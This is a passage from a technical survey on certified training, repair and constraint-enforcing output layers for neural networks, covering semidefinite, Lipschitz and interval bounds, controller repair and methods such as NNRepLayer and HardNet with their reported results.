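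Soletskyi and Dalrymple call the tolerance δ the only critically important setting. If it is too large, the tracked bound drifts away from the true semidefinite bound and the finished network is unsafe. If it is too small, the program spends nearly all its time on the proof and hardly updates the weights. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the bound they recompute after training with the optimisation package CVXPY.

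The results also include only the most accurate safe network of each size, found by an automated search over δ, the learning rate and three other settings. They omit the number of runs that ended with an unsafe network. The largest experiment is harder to repeat because the list of best settings gives hidden layers of 60 units for 40 inputs, while the results give 120.

Only the inner class has this protection, because the bound for a sphere also covers the ball inside it. A vehicle controller could have the same problem if the region where it must brake surrounded the region where it must not brake.

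### Measured gaps between semidefinite and linear bounds

Soletskyi and Dalrymple measured how loose linear and semidefinite bounds are by taking the gap between each bound and the highest output that a gradient search could find. For the linear bound they used α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bound. They tested ten networks of each size, both with random weights and after ordinary training. In almost all cases the gap for α-CROWN was about ten times the gap for the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite gap hardly grew with the number of inputs when the region was a ball, and grew less than proportionally when it was a box. Ordinary training made both gaps much wider, so tests on random networks alone would understate how loose the bounds are on trained ones.

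For networks with one hidden layer, *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives conditions under which a related semidefinite relaxation has no gap.

The difference matters just as much for what a verifier can prove. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted the test images on which a network is provably correct for every change up to a given Euclidean distance. On a small handwritten-digit network, a search for harmful changes found none for 54% of the images, so no verifier could prove more than that. A full semidefinite relaxation proved 53% but took about 0.3 hours per image, while α-CROWN took 1.2 seconds per image and proved 1.5%.

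Linear methods do badly here because they build their relaxation on the smallest box that contains the ball. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so for 40 inputs and a ball of radius 1, they are 6.3 from the centre. The outer sphere, of radius 1.3, lies almost entirely inside the box, because a point on it is outside only if one of its 40 coordinates is larger than 1 in absolute value. A method that required safe outputs on the whole box would therefore force the network to misclassify almost the entire outer class.

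SDP-CROWN keeps the linear method but uses a semidefinite argument to correct the constant term of each linear bound, which adds one parameter per layer. On a photograph classifier with about 65,000 neurons, it verified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5% and the upper limit was 72.5%. Chiu and colleagues describe full semidefinite methods as prohibitive above 10,000 neurons. On the small digit network, though, SDP-CROWN verified only 32.5% of the images. The full relaxation verified more, and a slower linear method that adds case splits and extra constraints verified 41%. Chiu and colleagues use SDP-CROWN to check finished networks, which they had trained so that the outputs change slowly as the input changes.

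### Limiting how fast the output can change

A limit on how fast the output changes is a behavioural constraint in its own right, and it covers every possible input. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

A Lipschitz constant L and one known output together bound a function's output over a whole region. If f(0) = −1 and L = 1, then f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in the unit ball. The function ‖x‖ − 1 meets both conditions and separates the two spheres perfectly, so a Lipschitz limit would in principle be enough for this task.

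Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, enforce such a limit with the ordinary three steps of ADMM. They can do so because they found a set of weights onto which a projection is possible. A single unit, f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₀x), shows how. Its Lipschitz constant is |w₀w₁|, and the weights with |w₀w₁| ≤ 1 don't form a convex set. A semidefinite condition, in the one-unit case, says that the constant is at most 1 if some positive number t satisfies

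t²w₀² + w₁² ≤ 2t.

With t fixed at 1, this becomes w₀² + w₁² ≤ 2, which describes a disc. The disc is convex and lies inside the set of compliant weights, and projecting onto it only shrinks the weights. For larger networks, t becomes a diagonal matrix T with one entry per unit, and the projection is a semidefinite program.

Fixing t also excludes some networks that comply, such as the one with weights w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0.4. Its constant is 0.8, but its weights lie outside the disc. The projection would shrink them to about 1.39 and 0.28, cutting the constant to 0.38. With t = 0.25, the projection would leave them unchanged. Pauli and colleagues therefore suggest training an ordinary network first, then taking T from an analysis of that network.

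The projected copy of the weights provably satisfies the limit after every round, so it is the copy to deploy, as in pruning.

Their experiments, however, test a different version of the method, which adds a multiple of L² to the loss instead of fixing a limit, so training determines the size of L. The table compares this version with ordinary training and with L₂ regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights. "Bound on L" is the value proved for the finished network.

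| Data | Training | Accuracy | Bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | Ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 13 s |
| Points in a plane | L₂ penalty | 86.10% | 69.5 | 17 s |
| Points in a plane | Lipschitz penalty | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Handwritten digits | L₂ penalty | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Handwritten digits | Lipschitz penalty | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

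On the digits, the bound fell by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but training took 45 times as long. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the images were reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

The robustness guarantee depends on the ratio of the score differences to L, so a small L isn't enough by itself. Halving all the output weights and offsets halves both L and the score differences, which leaves every decision unchanged. If the right digit leads by 5 points and L is 8.74, no change to the image with Euclidean length below about 0.40 can alter the decision. Pauli and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the images, and they don't report distances of this kind.

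The paper also disproves an earlier proposal for a more accurate version of the semidefinite condition, in which T could have entries off the diagonal. Pauli and colleagues found a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet the condition would have certified any limit on that constant, however small. The theorem behind the condition was therefore false, and training against it would not have guaranteed that a network met the certified limit.

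*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022), a later paper also co-written by Pauli, replaces ADMM with logarithmic barriers, which are loss terms that grow without limit as the weights approach the edge of the allowed set. They keep the weights inside the set during training. The paper uses this method to train digit classifiers with guaranteed Lipschitz bounds. Later work on global Lipschitz bounds includes *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025).

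A global limit has to hold even for inputs the network never receives in operation, so it is an imprecise way to prove something about one region. For the photograph classifier with 65,000 neurons, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% of the images, while SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, even though Chiu and colleagues had trained the network to keep that product small.

### Certified training with interval bounds

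Most research on training against bounds has the more modest goal of keeping an image's label the same when every pixel changes by at most ε, so each region is a tiny box around one data point. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that the label holds throughout the box. Each proof covers only one image's box, so a user who needs a guarantee for a new image has to run the verifier on it.

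The basic method computes interval bounds on the class scores over the box, takes the worst scores these bounds allow, and trains on the resulting loss. Training starts with very small boxes and widens them gradually. Recent methods mix in a weaker term. MTL-IBP, from 2024, minimises

α·(loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α)·(loss at the worst input a search can find).

SABR (2023) computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial input, rather than on the whole input region. The resulting loss is not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so any guarantee must come from running a verifier after training.

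Intervals work best in training even though they are the loosest bounds, partly because networks adapt to them, as Gowal and colleagues found. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a second reason from earlier work, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The boxes here are also small. With ε = 2/255, each pixel changes by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps, whereas the inner ball in the spheres task contains an entire class.

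Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, starts from a teacher network trained on harmful inputs. A second network, the student, learns to give the teacher's answers even when its input has been altered, while an interval term makes the student's robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of the images, but the verifier couldn't prove the teacher's robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student withstood the attacks on 68.4% and had a certified accuracy of 65.1%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.2%.

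In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the older methods with an automated search over all their settings. The table combines their results with those of Melis and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

| Data and ε | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
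| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals only | 69.2% | 56.0% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals only | 51.0% | 35.4% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
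| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |

Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting they tested. The claim doesn't hold on Tiny ImageNet, where the retuned MTL-IBP is 2.5 points ahead. For the larger changes on CIFAR-10, progress has almost stopped. Plain interval training reached 35.0% in 2021, and the best ReLU network in the table is less than one point better. SortNet reaches 40.4%, but it uses a special architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever its weights are.

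Even these figures are too favourable. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they report, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, the results were worse for every method at ε = 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate the proof for any individual image, but it leads to overestimating how often a proof will succeed on new ones.

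Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Checking the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change the set of best trade-offs.

### Splitting the region while training

Interval bounds can also cover a large region if the program divides the region into small enough boxes. Abstraction-refinement-guided training (ART), which Xuankang Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this during training. It bounds the outputs on each box, and the safety term of its loss is the sum of the amounts by which these bounds break the specification. ART reduces this term by taking gradient steps on the weights and by splitting the boxes that contribute most to it.

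Splitting keeps the program from changing weights that were already safe. The earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) complies with a limit of 1.5, but its interval bound is 2, so the safety term starts at 0.5. One split at x = 0 reduces that term to zero without changing the weights.

Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, use a loss that adds a safety term to an accuracy term. The two terms compete, as with any penalty, but once the safety term reaches zero, the specification provably holds on the entire region, and the program can detect this and stop. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the safety term to zero. Cohen and Stricman report that the method produced safe networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system.

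ACAS Xu suits this approach because each network has only five inputs. Halving every input range three times gives 32,768 boxes, which a computer can bound quickly. With 40 inputs, halving every range just once gives over a trillion boxes, which is too many. Even if the program splits only where it helps, Soletskyi and Dalrymple expect the number of pieces to grow exponentially when the region is large, so they accepted the extra computation of a semidefinite bound.

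## Repairing the weights of a network that is already trained

Training against a certified bound includes the requirement from the start, but often a developer already has a network that performs well, and a verifier then finds inputs on which it violates its specification. Repair changes the weights so that the network meets the specification, with as little other change as possible. The simplest repairs alter only the last layer, whose weights affect the output linearly.

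### Subtracting a constant from the output

Suppose one output must be at most 0 throughout a region, and its certified upper bound there is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from that output's offset in the last layer lowers the output by 0.3 for every input, so the certified bound falls to 0 and the new network provably complies. This repair always works for a single upper limit and needs no data or training.

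The repair also lowers outputs that should be positive. On the two concentric spheres, it misclassifies every outer point whose output was between 0 and 0.3. If 10% of the outer points are in that range, accuracy falls by five percentage points, minus whatever the repair gains by correcting inner points.

A loose bound makes the repair change the network more than necessary. The earlier network, with an interval bound of 2 and a limit of 1.5, already complied, but the repair would still subtract 0.5.

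For the ACAS Xu limit on the "clear of conflict" score, the side effects depend on which offsets change. The network gives the advisory with the lowest score, so lowering the "clear of conflict" score alone would satisfy the limit but make the network advise "clear of conflict" in some situations where the aircraft should turn. Lowering all five scores by the same amount also satisfies the limit and leaves every advisory unchanged.

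This method cannot repair every violation. If an output must stay between −1 and 1 but ranges from −1.2 to 1.5, no shift can bring all of it within bounds, because it spans 2.7 and the allowed interval spans only 2.

### Changing the weights of the last layer

For a given input, the network's output is w·h plus an offset, where h contains the values of the last hidden units and w contains the last layer's weights. If the earlier layers stay fixed, h does not change, so a limit on the output is a linear constraint on w. Finding the smallest change to w that satisfies this constraint is a convex problem.

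Suppose w = (1, 1), the offset is zero, and an input has features (2, 1). The output is 3 and the limit is 2. The smallest change moves w along the features:

w′ = w − ((w·h − 2)/‖h‖²)·h = (1, 1) − (1/5)·(2, 1) = (0.6, 0.8).

The output is now 2·0.6 + 0.8 = 2. But the output for an input with features (1, 3) has also changed, from 4 to 3, although nothing was wrong with it. The size of this side effect depends on how much the two inputs' features overlap. For an input with features (0, 1), the output falls only from 1 to 0.8, whereas subtracting 1 from the offset would have reduced it to 0.

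A second constraint can keep the output for the input with features (1, 3) at 4. The nearest solution is then w = (0.4, 1.2), which gives 2 and 4 as required. With only two weights, this leaves little room for further constraints. An input with features (3, 4), the sum of the other two, now has an output of 6 instead of 7. No w that meets the first two constraints can keep this output at 7, so requiring that too would make the repair infeasible.

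The same calculation can cover a whole region. Suppose interval propagation bounds the first feature between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1 for every input in the region. With positive weights, the output is largest at (2, 1), so w = (0.6, 0.8) keeps it at or below 2 across the region. If weights may be negative, the worst corner depends on their signs. A linear program can handle this with one extra variable per feature. The feature bounds stay valid because the repair doesn't change the earlier layers.

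In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn that the smallest change in the weights may not produce the smallest change in behaviour. For example, raising a first-layer weight from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.09 to a unit's input when the network's input is 9, but 1 when it is 100. They therefore minimise the original training loss together with the change in the weights. For the last layer, this is a convex quadratic program.

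They also found that repairing an earlier layer can work better. In one test, they trained a small network to rotate points by 45 degrees, then required its outputs to stay inside a diamond. The closer the repaired layer was to the input, the smaller the remaining errors.

### Keeping the same units switched on

Repairing an earlier layer is harder because changing its weights can switch later units on or off. If every unit stays on or off as before, the layers after the repaired one compute a fixed linear function, so the output is linear in the repaired layer's weights. A linear program can then find the smallest repair. Changing two layers at once would make the output nonlinear in the changed weights, because the weights of one layer are multiplied by those of the other.

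In 2021 Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur used this idea in a method they called provable repair. It keeps two copies of the network. The original weights decide which units are on, and the repaired weights compute the values. For example, suppose the network ReLU(x) must output at most 0.5 at x = 1. The unit in the original copy is on for positive x, so lowering the offset by 0.5 in the repaired copy gives an output of x − 0.5 for positive x and 0 otherwise. The output at x = 1 is then 0.5, which meets the requirement.

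The repaired network's output now jumps from 0 to −0.5 as x passes zero. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) rejects the method for robots because a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a sudden change in the command.

A repair at a single point adds only a few linear constraints. To repair a whole region, the program first divides it into pieces on which the same units are on. Within a piece, the output is linear in the input, so its maximum is at a corner. If the output meets the limit at every corner, it meets it on the entire piece, with no approximation. The original weights determine the pieces, so the repair cannot move them.

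The drawback is the number of corners. A box has twice as many with each added input, even before the program divides it. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, write that for networks the size of those in ACAS Xu, the method supports only two-dimensional input regions. Majd and colleagues say that it does not apply to networks with more than three inputs. This limit can only apply to repairing regions, because repairing a list of points doesn't require dividing anything.

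In 2023 Zhe Tao and colleagues published a version that preserves the architecture, so the result is an ordinary network without a second copy. One way to do this is to constrain each unit to keep its state at every corner. Suppose ReLU(wx + b) must be at most 0.5 for x from 0 to 1, starting from w = 1 and b = 0. Keeping the unit on requires b ≥ 0 and w + b ≥ 0, and meeting the limit requires b ≤ 0.5 and w + b ≤ 0.5. The solution w = 0.5, b = 0 satisfies all four constraints and gives a continuous function. Fixing each unit's state makes the problem easy to solve but excludes some valid repairs, such as ReLU(x − 0.5), which meets the limit but switches the unit off for small x.

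### Letting a solver choose which units are on

Majd and colleagues leave the pattern open in their method, NNRepLayer. It changes one layer, and each unit from that layer onwards gets a variable φ that must be 0 or 1 for each sample. If v is the unit's input, z its output, and l and u are bounds on v, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ v − l(1 − φ), z ≤ uφ.

These constraints give z = v when φ = 1 and z = 0 when φ = 0. If φ could take any value in between, they would allow the triangle from the linear relaxation. Restricting φ to 0 or 1 makes the description exact, but turns the problem into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can take very long to solve. For example, repairing the last of three hidden layers with 32 units and 150 samples involves 4,800 binary variables.

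Majd and colleagues used the method on a network that controls a prosthetic ankle. It reads the angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg and predicts the angle of the ankle. They imposed three kinds of requirement:

- the ankle angle must stay within a fixed range;
- the angle must not change faster than a set rate;
- for certain positions of the thigh, the ankle must avoid angles between 1 and 3 degrees.

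For the second and third kinds, repairing the last layer alone had no feasible solution. The table shows the results for 2,000 test inputs not used in the repair. In each cell, the first figure is the share of violations the method removed, and the second is the share of previously safe inputs that became violations. REASSURE, by Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, adds a patch to the network that changes the output only on the linear piece around each faulty input.

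| Method | Range | Rate | Positions to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99%, 0.09% | 98%, 0.19% | 93%, 0.11% |
| REASSURE | 97%, 0% | 19%, 85% | infeasible |
| Fine-tuning | 97%, 0.95% | 88%, 2.47% | 72%, 0.27% |
| Retraining from scratch | 98%, 0.65% | 98%, 0.28% | 76%, 0.12% |

NNRepLayer guarantees compliance only on the samples in the program, and in tests 1% to 7% of the violations on new inputs remained. Majd and colleagues also corrected the target outputs by hand, then continued fine-tuning and retraining until all the faulty repair samples complied. The methods therefore differ mainly in how well they generalise, and NNRepLayer has a large advantage over retraining only for the third requirement. It took 112 to 480 seconds on average, compared with 8 to 25 for fine-tuning.

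A healthy volunteer also walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, and the repaired networks stayed within the limits on angle and rate. This trial is a useful test of the device but does not strengthen the guarantee.

Majd and colleagues repaired layers of up to 256 units, and the largest took up to 10 hours. Changing only a random subset of a layer's units was more than 12 times as fast.

### Alternating between repair and verification

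A program can extend the guarantee from a list of samples to a whole region by running a verifier after each repair. If the verifier finds an input that violates the specification, the program adds it to the list and repairs the network again. The program stops when the verifier proves that the network meets the specification throughout the region.

Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) describe such a loop for NNRepLayer in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*. They tested it on the ankle-angle limit, counting the samples for which changing each input by up to 1 never led to a violation. This was true of 88% of the samples after the second round and all of them after the third. The test covers only inputs near the samples, so this result alone doesn't show that the limit holds across the whole region.

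The loop may never end. In Majd and colleagues' version, each round repairs only the newest violations, so a later repair can undo an earlier one. Keeping the old violations on the list prevents this, but the loop may still run forever because a region contains infinitely many inputs. For example, if each round halves the worst violation, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075 and so on, the violation approaches zero but never reaches it. If the constraint is a single upper limit and the certified bound is only 0.01 above it, subtracting 0.01 from the last offset completes the repair with hardly any effect on accuracy.

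SpecRepair, the method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, replaces the integer program with ordinary training:

1. Express the specification as a function of the input that is negative exactly where the network violates it. For the limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score, this function is 1,500 minus the score.
2. Search for inputs that make it negative, using a general-purpose optimiser.
3. Resume training with an extra loss term for each violation found, and adjust the weights of these terms after every iteration.
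4. Search again. If the search finds nothing, run a verifier.
5. If the verifier finds a violation that the search missed, return to step 3.

The search is much faster than a verifier, so the program typically needs the verifier only once.

The extra term, μ·max(0, violation), is proportional to the violation, so unlike a quadratic penalty alone, it can remove the violation completely. In the earlier problem of minimising (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, any μ of at least 4 gives exactly x = 1. Training a real network is a non-convex problem, so even a large μ may leave violations.

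SpecRepair stops after a fixed number of repair steps, so it always terminates but may not produce a safe network. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that it produced safe networks more often than comparable methods on ACAS Xu and two image tasks, while preserving accuracy. With enough time, a linear or mixed-integer program either finds a repair or proves that none exists for the given samples.

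### Projecting a controller's weights during training

The methods so far handle specifications for a single run of the network. To keep every trajectory of a controlled system safe, one can project the controller's weights after each training step. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, use the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input space, where its output is Kx + b for some K and b. Their method has four steps:

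1. Divide the possible states into cells, and the possible values of K and b into sets.
2. For every cell and every set, compute where the system could go in one step.
3. Discard the sets that could lead to an obstacle or to a cell with no safe set left. A cell with no remaining set is unsafe, and the guarantee does not cover trajectories that start there.
4. Train a small network for each remaining cell, projecting its weights so that K and b stay within an allowed set. Then combine these networks into one.

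For example, if the earlier vehicle on a line, which must stay between −1 and 1, moves by f(p) = Kp each second, its new position is (1 + K)p. This is always inside the range when K is between −2 and 0. If a training step raises K to 0.1, the projection sets it back to 0. When the hidden layers stay fixed, K and b depend linearly on the last layer's weights, so this kind of projection can be a linear program even for larger networks.

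The vehicle with K = 0 is safe but never moves, so it fails if it is supposed to reach the origin. Sun and Shoukry's projection guarantees safety for all time if the mathematical model of the system is right, but it does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal. For that, they have to verify the trained networks and retrain those that fail, possibly with a different allowed set, and this is not guaranteed to succeed. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle. As with any grid-based method, the number of cells limits how far it scales.

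### Verified repair of controllers in 2026

A controller's mistake may come many steps before the violation. A car that is already too close to an obstacle can't avoid it by braking, so the repair has to change what the controller did earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, which searches backwards from the violation for a step where a different action would prevent it. It computes the states the system could reach, step by step, until some of them lead to a violation, then looks for different actions in those states. If none helps, it goes back one more step and tries again. Finally, a solver looks for a single controller that satisfies all the resulting constraints.

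ReachECO always terminates, although it may return "unknown". It terminates because it applies only to controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and take one action in each, so a finite list of actions to try allows only finitely many repairs. The controllers in the experiments are trained by gradient descent but consist mainly of lookup tables, so a repair can change the action in one cell without affecting any other. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't separate its actions this way, as the last-layer example showed.

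In adaptive cruise control, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers in 19 seconds on average, including verification, and proved them safe for unlimited time. Given the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells. Fine-tuning the same type of controller in a loop with a verifier took 25 seconds and changed 97%. The average reward in this task rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs.

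The other two tasks were harder to verify:

- In a docking task, ReachECO certified all three controllers in 0.25 to 1.09 hours. One needed no repair at all. The least safe one had violated the specification in about a quarter of simulated runs, and repairing it changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.
- A car controller with two obstacles had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe. After 42 seconds and changes to 39 cells, it could. Kresse and colleagues point out that the original violation may have been real but rare, or a product of imprecise bounds.

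These systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name scaling to more as the most important remaining challenge.

A controller can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a controller whose safety proof is a barrier function B, itself a neural network. The signs are the reverse of those used earlier, so B is at most 0 at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones, and it must satisfy

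B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state), with λ between 0 and 1.

Once a barrier function B has been proved valid, a state where B is at most 0 can lead only to another such state. When a new obstacle appears, the proof no longer holds. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and repair B inside it, leaving B unchanged elsewhere.

The method first tries to repair only the last layer of B. If the controller stays fixed, all three conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can impose them at the points of a grid. A safety margin covers the states between grid points. For example, if B changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, requiring B ≤ −0.1 at the grid points ensures B ≤ 0 everywhere. If the linear program fails, the method also adjusts the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both B and the controller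 inside the box. A final check covers the transitions between the box and the rest of the state space.

The table gives the total repair time in seconds for the first three of five obstacles. The first two rows are control benchmarks known only as B1 and B2.

| Task | Obstacle 1 | Obstacle 2 | Obstacle 3 | Full retraining, obstacle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 67.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 1,516 |
| B2 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 10.9 | 1,310 |
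| Mountain car | 321.6 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 1,114 |
| Pendulum | 932.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | failed |

Lv and colleagues' method succeeded for every obstacle on all four tasks, while full retraining did not succeed within two hours for any later obstacle in the table. Their average speed-up of 17.3 is based on only three cases, with speed-ups from about 3 to 26. The linear program alone failed on the first obstacle in every task. It worked for most later ones because the method could start from the barrier function it had just repaired.

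The size of the box also matters. On the mountain car and pendulum tasks, a box 40% smaller than the default made the repair fail, and one 40% larger required retraining. After five obstacles, the controllers had lost 16.2% of their reward on average.

### Larger networks and language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, argue that repair methods with proofs often scale poorly to larger networks and may work only for particular activation functions. Their method, SHARPEN, comes without a proof. It estimates which units contribute most to a fault, then adjusts those units' weights by evolutionary search. They use it to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer), improve resistance to adversarial inputs and reduce unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

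A repair counts as successful in this setting if the measured rate of violations falls below a threshold. Such a repair can make a network much better without satisfying a hard constraint, since some triggers may still work. In the backdoor example, the search for faulty units also compares the network with a clean version of the same model. A developer who had that clean version could deploy it instead.

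Last-layer repair still applies to language models. Their attention layers multiply computed values together, so fixing which units are on no longer makes the output linear in the input. But for a given prompt, the features entering the last layer are fixed, and the score of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is linear in that layer's weights. Requiring the first token of a refusal to outscore every other token therefore imposes linear constraints on those weights. The same holds for each later token of a fixed refusal, since the text before it is known. If the constraints are feasible and the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a convex program can find weights that make it give this refusal to every prompt on a list. This doesn't work for models that also use the last layer's weights to read their input, because the repair would change the features too.

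The guarantee would cover only the exact prompts on the list, because rewording a prompt changes its features and the constraints do not apply to the new features. The same weights also score the next token for every other prompt, so the outputs for harmless prompts with similar features would move towards a refusal, just as the output for the input with features (1, 3) moved from 4 to 3.

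## Making the output feasible by construction

A developer can leave a network's weights unconstrained and add a final step that turns whatever the network computes into an allowed output. Certified training and repair instead search for weights that make every output acceptable, and then need a proof that they found them. For the ACAS Xu limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score, a final step could check the three conditions on the input and, if they all hold, replace any score above 1,500 with 1,500. All 45 networks would then meet the limit, whatever their weights. Scores for other inputs would stay the same, whereas lowering an offset changes the score everywhere. However, the score may jump at the edge of the region where the conditions hold.

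### Projecting the output instead of the weights

For a single input, the allowed outputs often form a simple convex set, even when the weights that keep a whole region of inputs within the limit do not. Projection, which was intractable for weights, is then easy. Suppose a network has two outputs that must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. If it computes (2, 1), the sum is 1 too high, and the nearest allowed point is (1.5, 0.5). In general, for a limit a·y ≤ b, the layer returns

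y − (max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖²)·a.

This is the formula from last-layer repair, with outputs in place of weights. But the layer applies it to each input, so the guarantee covers inputs that were not specified in advance, and no verifier has to search for the worst-case input.

A layer added only after training moves good outputs that the network has learned to produce. Most methods keep the layer in place during training so that the loss measures the corrected output. However, the layer maps the raw outputs (2, 1) and (3, 2) to the same point, (1.5, 0.5), so moving the raw output further out along (1, 1) doesn't change the corrected output. If the target is (1, 0), the squared error of the corrected output falls fastest along that same line, so this example gives the network no signal to move inside the limit.

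### Several linear limits in one formula

With more than one limit, finding the nearest allowed point generally requires an optimisation solver. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid the solver by settling for an allowed point that need not be the nearest. Their layer handles constraints of the form

l(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ u(x),

where each row of the matrix A(x) is one constraint, and the matrix and both limits may change with the input x. The layer returns

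y + A⁺·[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since A times A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying this result by A shows that the formula brings each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the value of each satisfied one unchanged. Suppose the outputs must also satisfy y₂ ≤ 1. The point (2, 1) already does, so the formula keeps y₂ at 1 and returns (1, 1), although the nearest allowed point is still (1.5, 0.5).

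The guarantee is exact, apart from rounding errors, and holds from the first training step. It holds only if, for every input, at least one output satisfies all the constraints and the rows of A(x) are linearly independent, so there can't be more rows than output variables. For example, setting a separate range for each of two output variables and limiting their sum takes three rows, which is too many. For such cases, Min and Azizan suggest a version that calls a convex solver for every input.

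They also prove that if plain networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The proof bounds the error after the correction in terms of the error before it. The result rules out the possibility that only near-constant networks satisfy the constraints, but it doesn't show that training will find a good network.

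One experiment fitted a curve that had to avoid certain areas. The training data were 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test covered −2 to 2. A plain network broke the limits by up to 3.16 and had a mean squared error of 1.85. With the layer, the violation was zero and the error was 0.16. Outside the training range, the layer guarantees zero violation but not the lower error.

In another experiment, a simulated vehicle must avoid two elliptical obstacles. Each obstacle has a barrier function h, and the controller must never let h fall faster than α·h, for a fixed positive α. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. For this vehicle, the rate of change of h is linear in the control command, so the requirement fits the formula. The table compares the results.

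| Controller | Average cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.9 | 157.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 480.1 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480.2 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 518.9 | 0 |
| Solver correcting a standard controller | 948.3 | 0 |

DC3, which Priya Donti and colleagues introduced in 2021, fills in some outputs to satisfy the equations and then takes gradient steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. The method in the last row also satisfies the constraints exactly, but it only keeps each command close to that of a controller that ignores obstacles, whereas HardNet learns to lower the objective for the whole path. Both safe results depend on the equations of motion being right.

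### Convex sets and repeated projections

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) again maps the output to the nearest feasible point, but without the earlier limit on the number of constraints. Its layer accepts any non-empty convex set that can be split into two sets that are each easy to project onto. The constraints can be, for example, any combination of ranges, linear equations and inequalities, and limits on the length of a vector, and the set can depend on the input.

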